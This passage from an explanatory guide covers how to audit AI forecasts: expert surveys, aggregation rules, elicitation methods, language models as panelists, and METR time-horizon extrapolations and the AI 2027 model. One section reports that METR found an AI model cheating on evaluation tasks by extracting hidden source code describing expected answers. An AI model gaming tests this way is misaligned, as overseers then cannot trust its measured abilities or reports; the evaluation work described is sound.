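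The experts as a whole differed more clearly from other groups. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 percent of forecasts. Where the two differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they expected self-driving cars to provide 8 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the experts expected 20 percent. But superforecasters were more optimistic about drug discovery, expecting AI-discovered drugs to account for 45 percent of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 percent.

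A standing panel can also become less representative as people leave. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, then by another 4 percent. If sceptics drop out sooner, the panel's average forecast will shift towards faster progress even if nobody changes their mind. An auditor checking a trend should ask for the results from only the people who answered in every wave being compared.

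### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest known disagreement between superforecasters and experts concerns human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute studied it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general went through four stages:

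1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons for them.
2. Participants joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers mixed superforecasters and experts in new teams, which debated the questions again.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and the participants made their final forecasts.

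The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but it could not wait until 2100 to pay people. It therefore also rewarded the participants who best predicted what other participants would forecast. Prizes for good written explanations gave people a reason to try to persuade each other. These payments encouraged effort, but a participant could predict colleagues' forecasts well and still be wrong about extinction.

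The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at about 1 percent, and the median expert at about 6 percent. Grace and colleagues give the following medians for extinction caused by AI. The intervals show how much each median might have differed with another sample of similar people.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95 percent interval |
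|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38 percent | 0.10 to 0.75 percent |
| AI experts | 3 percent | 0.49 to 10 percent |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2 percent | 1.00 to 4.03 percent |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75 percent | 1.9 to 14 percent |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', although the group was small and the intervals overlap slightly. Using the AI experts' median instead of the superforecasters' would therefore make the expected benefit of a programme to reduce the risk about eight times as large.

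Months of debate did not close the gap, and few participants changed their minds much. The institute later tried again with eight weeks of structured discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

One explanation is selection, since people who think extinction is likely are more inclined to make a career of preventing it. The tournament's experts came partly from communities concerned about extinction, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The nuclear and biological experts' answers fit this explanation, because their median estimate for extinction from AI was five times the superforecasters' even though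 AI is not their field.

The experts may instead know something the superforecasters don't. A specialist who has spent years studying how AI systems fail may see a danger that a generalist can't assess in a few months. This explains the AI experts' answers better than those of the nuclear and biological experts, who had no such advantage.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly quickly, where expecting little change is often right. That habit may also lead them to underestimate the risk from a technology with no precedent, but it could equally be the right response to a long history of failed predictions of doom. Track records can't settle this, because neither group has ever had a forecast of extinction scored, and both went on to underestimate AI progress.

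Different expectations about the next few years probably explain only part of the gap. LEAP's superforecasters and experts mostly agree about the near future of AI, although LEAP has different experts and began three years later. The groups may disagree more about what happens once AI is very capable, such as whether people could keep control of it. A government can ask for forecasts of those intermediate steps instead of another estimate of extinction risk.

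The tournament also shows why a combined figure can depend on who is recruited. If the institute had pooled everyone's answers and recruited twice as many experts, the median estimate of extinction risk would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

### Turning five answers into one

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The mean is 15.2 percent and the median is 5 percent.

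A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 percent becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.042, which converts to a probability of about 4.0 percent.

The rules react differently when one expert changes an answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
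|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 percent | 5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1 to 0.001 percent | 15.2 percent | 5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Middle answer rises from 5 to 10 percent | 16.2 percent | 10 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Highest answer rises from 50 to 90 percent | 23.2 percent | 5 percent | 6.1 percent |

The mean is the right rule if one of the experts is correct and the official has no idea which. It is also easy to use in a cost calculation, because the average of the five expected losses equals the loss calculated from the mean. But high answers dominate the mean when most of the others are small. A single answer of 50 percent keeps the mean of five at 10 percent or more, whatever the other four experts answer.

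The median protects the result from typing errors, misread questions and people who exaggerate to get attention. But it discards a lot of information, since it would still be 5 percent if the two most worried experts had answered 6 and 7 percent.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small probabilities, so it changes substantially if an expert answers 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, so an official gets the same result by updating before or after combining. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, updating each expert's answer first gives 22 percent, while updating the average gives 26. The main defect of the geometric mean is that one answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, so it suits panels whose extreme answers are well considered.

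If a precaution is worth its cost only when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, the mean would justify buying it but the other two rules would not. Organisers should therefore choose a rule before they see the answers, and should also publish the results of the alternatives. When the rules disagree this much, the official should also find out why one expert's probability is 500 times another's.

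### How the rule moves the AI Impacts dates

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a curve. It fits a full curve to each person's points, then averages the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested both steps on the 2023 data.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. It can match any two of the points but often misses the third. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski judged that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he substituted curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. He developed the method for fitting those curves himself and keeps it proprietary, but he published the fitted results so others can check them.

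The averaging rule had a larger effect. For each year, Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the mean. For early years, a minority who are confident of fast progress pull the mean above the median, and for distant years, a minority who doubt the event will ever happen pull it below. Switching to the median therefore moves the early dates later and the late dates earlier, but barely moves the 50 percent date.

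His preferred analysis also combines the questions about HLMI and full automation of labour, giving them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

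(The 2110 for full automation is slightly different from the published 2116, which Adamczewski also uses in his text.)

Most of the table's shift in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the answers about full automation, not from using the median. The 2843 date is a better example of the mean's effect. It is that late because a large minority gave full automation little chance of ever happening, not because many respondents expected it in the 29th century.

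An auditor would do better to keep the two questions separate. The combined date of 2073 isn't the 50 percent date for either question, and it hides a disagreement that nobody has explained. The practical argument for combining them is that readers rarely see the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

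The median, however, can swing on a few answers when opinion is polarised. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100 percent. Suppose 51 of 100 experts say 2 percent and 49 say 98 percent. The median is 2 percent. If two people change sides, it jumps to 98 percent, while the mean only moves from 49 to 51 percent. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

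He could not use the geometric mean of odds without altering the data, because too many of the individual curves reach 0 or 100 percent. He found that the mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean would if every probability below 10 percent were raised to 10 percent and every one above 90 percent were lowered to 90 percent. The published method therefore gives little weight to the difference between a 5 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance.

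The shaded band on the survey's published chart can also mislead readers about how much respondents disagreed. It shows only how precisely the survey measured the average curve, and it is narrow because so many people replied. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

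Organisers can also improve the answers before combining them. The best-known procedure is Delphi, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers in light of the summary.
4. The facilitator repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, then usually reports the median.

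Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But answers can still converge because people dislike being outliers, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. An auditor should ask for the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them.

The IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, adds a conversation and drops any attempt to reach consensus:

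1. Experts investigate the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows them the anonymous spread of answers. They discuss the evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Discussion at this point can catch misunderstandings like the one over LEAP's progress scenarios. It can also spread one persuasive person's mistake to the whole group, which is why the second estimate is private.

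Delphi and IDEA normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions:

1. The analyst prepares perhaps 10 to 20 test questions from the same field. The analyst knows or will soon learn the answers, but the experts don't know them.
2. For each question, experts give a value they are 95 percent sure the answer exceeds, a median, and a value they are 95 percent sure it falls below.
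3. The analyst checks how often the true answers fall in each of the four ranges that these values create. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.
4. The analyst also measures how informative the answers are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges.
5. Multiplying the calibration and information scores gives each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
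6. The analyst uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

The next table applies this to three invented experts and 20 test questions. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
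| Dina, well calibrated and fairly precise | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 76 percent |
| Emil, precise but overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1 percent |
| Farah, well calibrated but vague | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 23 percent |

Emil's confident, narrow ranges might impress a minister, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them when only two should have.

Performance weights are hard to obtain for unprecedented events, because step 1 needs questions that test the same skill as the real one. An analyst can ask about next year's benchmark scores or spending on data centres, but someone who predicts those well may still be poor at judging whether people would lose control of a superhuman system. Very small probabilities make forecasters even harder to compare. There are no events comparable to extinction from AI to count. Even if there were 100 independent ones, a forecaster who gave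 each a 0.38 percent chance would expect none or one to happen, and a forecaster who gave each 3 percent would expect about three, a difference that chance could easily hide.

LEAP offers a partial substitute. The institute plans to examine how panelists' accuracy on short-term questions relates to their long-term forecasts. If the most accurate panelists expect slower progress, for example, that will be a reason to lean towards later dates, and the reason will be stronger the more the short-term questions have in common with the long-term ones.

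### Language models as panelists

An organiser may try to enlarge a panel cheaply by asking several language models for a probability, or by telling one model to answer as an economist, a general and a sceptical computer scientist. The more the answers share the same mistakes, the less they add.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and returned one probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from that probability to get the model's error, then correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with that average correlation count as about 1.2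 independent sources.

The models were also less accurate than the human crowd. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus community scored 0.084. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. A government that used the models to estimate the chances of various AI incidents might therefore get a set of figures that were too high.

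Some of the models may have learned the answers in training, so Spiro set aside the 27 percent of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78, and the models' Brier scores rose to between 0.212 and 0.248, compared with 0.100 for the community. This test probably understates the models' accuracy, since it also removes easy questions that they answered correctly without having seen the outcome.

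Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors reflects surprises that nobody could have predicted, because each error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast. Two forecasters who each answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently and shared no bias. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". A fair comparison would calculate the human figure in the same way, on the same questions. Whatever the cause of the correlation, averaging the three models removes little of their error.

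These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without searching for news. Newer systems may well be more accurate, but that wouldn't make their errors independent. An organiser would have to repeat the test with the models on the panel, preferably on events that happened after those models were trained.

Models could also make human panels less independent if many panelists consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After he accounted for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters may also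 be less inclined than a busy official to copy a model's answer.

Simulated experts are likely to share even more errors, because they are all the same model, so adding more of them hardly helps. Their answers may still vary widely, which makes the panel look diverse, but some of that variety comes from the personas the organiser chose. A report that lists 50 simulated experts beside 20 real ones should give the two sets of answers separately, name the model and publish the instructions it was given. LEAP's organisers could also ask their panelists whether they consulted a model before answering, and which one.

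## How to test a quantitative forecasting model

A quantitative model is easier to test than a survey, where respondents leave most of their reasoning unstated. An auditor can change an input, run the model again and see how much the forecast shifts. Judging which input changes are reasonable is harder.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

A simple and widely used model of AI progress extends METR's time horizon into the future. Its inputs are the horizon of the best current AI system, the time the horizon takes to double, and the horizon a system would need for the work in question. The forecast also depends on a premise that isn't in the formula, which is that a system with that horizon on METR's tasks could do real work of the same length.

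date = today + doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 12 hours to 96 multiplies the horizon by eight, which takes three doublings.

Suppose a department wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, so the horizon must grow 13.9-fold, or by 3.8 doublings. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each based on a different period.

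| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 11.1 months | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 16.3 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 24.5 months | February 2028 |

The choice of period moves the predicted date by 13 months. The shortest period probably reflects current methods best, but it contains few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The longest has more data, but METR had to combine new estimates with old ones for models from before 2023. An auditor should ask why the forecaster chose a particular period, and whether they already knew what date it would give.

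"Today" in the formula should be the release date of the current best model. A forecaster who used Opus 4.6's horizon in August 2026 and counted from August, rather than from the model's release, would forecast a date six months too late.

The tasks METR includes also affect the trend. When it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

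Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of the easy stretch in 2024. This may partly explain why the trend since 2024 is so fast, and if so, extending it to month-long tasks would give too early a date.

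### The March correction and newer figures

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The example above combines a 12-hour figure from after the correction with doubling times from before it.

A 20 percent difference in horizons between versions of the data matters less than the choice of trend period. If the starting horizon is 20 percent lower, the forecast date is later by about a third of a doubling, or about a month when the doubling time is 89 days. If only the end of a two-year trend is 20 percent lower, the doubling time rises from 89 days to about 92. An auditor should still recalculate everything from one version of the data, because another forecast may depend more heavily on the models whose horizons differ.

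METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

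If a work week is 40 hours, a work-month is 2.1 doublings, or 7.4 months, away. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026 gives April 2027, between the first two dates in the table. These inputs are third-hand and rounded, so anyone basing a decision on them should take the values and intervals from METR's own report. Because the tasks changed, the 12-hour and 40-hour figures are also not directly comparable.

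### How METR's modelling choices move its estimates

A horizon looks like a measurement, but METR gets it by fitting a curve. For each AI model, it assumes that the probability of success falls with the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is far below the 50 percent horizon when β is small.

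For Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes. A department that needs 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks must wait for 7.2 doublings instead of 3.8. At 131 days per doubling, the wait is 31 months instead of 16. This assumes that both horizons double at the same rate, which METR finds is roughly true.

METR (2026) tested its own choices in a study published in March, concentrating on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

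| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model a better record surprisingly shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to pull the long-task end of the curve down, so the shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task.

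The public tasks matter because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them that involve AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long, since a task can rank among the longest partly because its time was overestimated.

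Most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon but kept it within METR's very wide confidence interval, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month in 22 months if it starts at the bottom of that range and in 6 months if it starts at the top. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. One of the measure's main authors also wrote, in a January note on its limits (METR, 2026), that many people overstate its precision.

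### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Time to a work-month, at 131 days per doubling |
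|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16.7 months |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.3 months |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | already passed |

Counting cheating as success clearly overstates what the model can do for an employer, whose problems don't come with a hidden answer. But counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model.

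METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but citing the 11.3 hours as evidence that the trend is continuing would then be circular, because METR had already relied on the trend to reach its conclusion.

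The premises register therefore needs a note on scoring beside the current time horizon for any recent model. It also needs a note on range, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite METR used until November.

### From the benchmark to real work

METR bases its human completion times on skilled contractors who have never seen the project. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, rather than to what someone who already knows the code could do.

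This can change the date a lot. If an experienced employee needs only a fifth of the contractor's time, a 12-hour horizon equals 2.4 hours of that employee's work. Reaching a month of the experienced employee's work then takes 2.3 more doublings, which adds about 10 months at 131 days per doubling.

METR's older tasks also had clear instructions and automatic scoring, which few jobs have. METR's researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times came from a very small, biased sample of people. In the November update, METR's staff assessed evaluations designed by AI models, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful.

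The strongest claim of a gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the commentator Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's measure are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

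If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the date by five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because the horizon in OpenAI's data rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. If it is growing, no fixed correction would be enough, and the forecaster would need a separate doubling time for real work.

But in company data, unlike in a benchmark, employees choose the tasks, and they may give the AI harder work as it improves. Its success rate on 16-minute tasks could then stay flat while its ability rises. A company could check for this by running its old and new models on the same sample of past requests.

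### The timelines model behind AI 2027

Alongside *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and colleagues published a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. One version of their model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. Another started with a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. They ran each version many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen, which produced a spread of dates.

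The horizon version differed from the formula above in two ways. It allowed AI to speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived, and in some of the simulations each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the next doubling takes T, the time for n doublings is then:

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite in about 3.6 years. The next table starts from 12 hours and leaves out the effect of AI on research speed.

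| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 16 months | 14 months |
| One work-year | 32 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 75 months | 36 months |

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later caught the error in LEAP, published a long attack on the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that Lifland and colleagues had given too little reason for this curve's very strong assumption that the horizon becomes infinite by a certain date.

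A related objection was that the result barely depended on the starting horizon. If the current horizon were 12 seconds instead of 12 hours, the curve with shrinking doubling times would reach a work-year in 37 months instead of 23, and the curve with constant doubling times would take 83 months instead of 32. A 3,600-fold error in the main measurement delays the shrinking curve's result by only 14 months, so that result comes mostly from the assumption about the curve. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because it keeps the first doubling at 131 days. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a system with a 12-second horizon should be at an earlier and slower part of the curve.

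titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it did not match METR's horizons for past systems. A model can miss the past and still be right about the future if something has changed, but its makers then have to say what changed and when.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism and made corrections, but defended the idea of an accelerating curve. An AI system that could do everything the best people can do could do tasks of any length, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than any constant doubling time allows. He also expected that going from one-year to two-year tasks would take less new skill than earlier doublings. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it starts or that 10 percent is the right rate.

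Past data help less than one might expect in distinguishing a curve with a constant doubling time from one with a shrinking doubling time. Both can pass exactly through GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The constant curve has a doubling time of 138 days and reaches a horizon of one work-month 17 months after Opus 4.6. The shrinking curve has a next doubling time of 85 days and reaches a work-month in nine months. For August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the constant curve implies a horizon of 288 minutes and the shrinking curve 201. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, which favours the shrinking curve, but its interval ran from 117 to 480 and so included both values. A single acceleration around 2024, followed by a new constant rate, would look much the same as a shrinking doubling time.

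METR published more direct evidence about acceleration in November 2026, in a report on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months.

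Whether the acceleration will continue depends on its cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, an effect that could compound as the AI improves. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change, and spending cannot accelerate forever. Outsiders can record METR's estimate in a register but can't test it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing.

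The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. The new one calculates how computing power and research labour, human and artificial, combine to produce progress. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. A METR researcher later published a simplified version, as METR (2026) mentions in a progress report. Simplified versions help in an audit because if one gives nearly the same date as the original, the parts it leaves out probably have little effect on that date.

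The project's forecasts then moved earlier again. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. This removes log2(3), or 1.58, doublings. At four months per doubling, the forecast date moves about six months earlier without any change in what current models can do. The required horizon is a judgement, and no benchmark can measure it until someone has automated coding.

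After METR's report on Anthropic, the project published another update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the move towards earlier dates but disagrees with the project about 2027, putting the chance of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research that year somewhat below 50 percent. An auditor who finds this many revisions should ask what prompted each one, because new measurements and changes of mind belong in different rows of the register. The auditor should assess the scenario's record of dated predictions separately, since a weak model can be right by luck.

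### Changing the inputs one at a time or together

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Analysts usually change one input at a time and keep the others at their central values. This requires few model runs and is easy to explain, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The extrapolation formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings, so the effects of these two inputs interact. Starting from 12 hours, with a doubling time of 131 days and a requirement of one work-month, the formula gives 16.3 months. Lengthening the doubling time alone to 196.5 days adds 8.2 months, and raising the requirement alone to a work-year adds 15.4. Adding both effects to the starting result gives 39.9 months, but changing both inputs at once gives 47.6, because the longer doubling time also applies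 to the extra doublings.

Interactions between changes can also make their combined effect smaller than their separate effects suggest. In METR's study, using the same slope for every model cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30 percent, and adjusting for errors in the human times cut it by 36 percent. An auditor who treated these effects as independent would expect both changes together to give a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes, but METR calculated 7 hours 51 minutes. With the common slope in place, the adjustment for errors lowered the horizon by only 6 percent, so the two changes seem to correct much of the same distortion.

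A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together across their ranges. The small example below uses two values for each input and runs every combination.

| Current horizon | Required horizon | Doubling time 88.6 days | Doubling time 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Work-month | 8 months | 18 months |
| 6 hours | Work-month | 14 months | 31 months |
| 24 hours | Work-year | 19 months | 41 months |
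| 6 hours | Work-year | 24 months | 54 months |

The analyst can then divide the variance of the eight results among the inputs. If every combination is equally likely, the doubling time accounts for 48 percent, the required horizon for 35 percent, the current horizon for 11 percent and interactions for the other 6 percent. With these ranges, better evidence about the doubling time would narrow the forecast much more than a better measurement of the current horizon.

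The ranges chosen for the inputs are premises too. Widening the range for the current horizon to 5 to 66 hours would make it account for more of the variance, while a requirement fixed by law would account for none. Inputs may also be correlated. If METR's tasks favour new models, for example, the current horizon will look longer and the doubling faster than they really are, so the analyst shouldn't draw the two values independently.

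When a model has many inputs, an analyst can't run every combination and usually draws a few thousand at random. Statisticians then report two figures for each input, often called Sobol indices. The first-order index is the share of the variance in the model's output that the input explains by itself, and the total index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, testing that input alone will be misleading.

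Testing one input at a time also leaves most combinations unexplored, as Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni illustrated with geometry. If each input's range is one side of a cube, all the one-at-a-time tests lie within the largest ball that fits inside. With three inputs, the ball fills 52 percent of the cube, but with ten, it fills only 0.25 percent of the cube's ten-dimensional equivalent. A model of AI progress can easily have ten uncertain inputs, and the earliest and latest dates tend to be in the corners, where several inputs are at their extremes together.

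Sarma and colleagues want people outside the forecasting groups to stress-test influential timeline models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. Stress tests and sensitivity analyses require the model's code and input ranges, so an auditor should ask for both. If the producers refuse, the auditor can rebuild a rough version of the model from its written description, as in the tables above.

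### Risk models that multiply probabilities

Some models estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps. For instance, AI must become capable enough, someone must deploy it, it must escape control, and people must fail to stop the damage. The modeller estimates the chance of each step and multiplies the estimates, which is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A modeller who pictures today's AI systems when estimating the chance that people fail to stop the damage has not made that assumption, because the earlier steps involve a more capable AI that has already escaped control.

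Multiplying the average probabilities of a forecast's steps can hide how uncertain the result is. Suppose there are four steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The average for each is 50 percent, and multiplying the four averages gives 6.25 percent. But the result is 0.01 percent if all four probabilities are 10 percent, and about 66 percent if all four are 90 percent.

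| Steps with a 90 percent probability | Share of cases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01 percent |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09 percent |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81 percent |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3 percent |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.6 percent |

The mean across the cases is 6.25 percent, but the median is 0.81 percent. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the worst case. One low probability makes the whole product small, so most combinations have a low risk and a few have a very high one.

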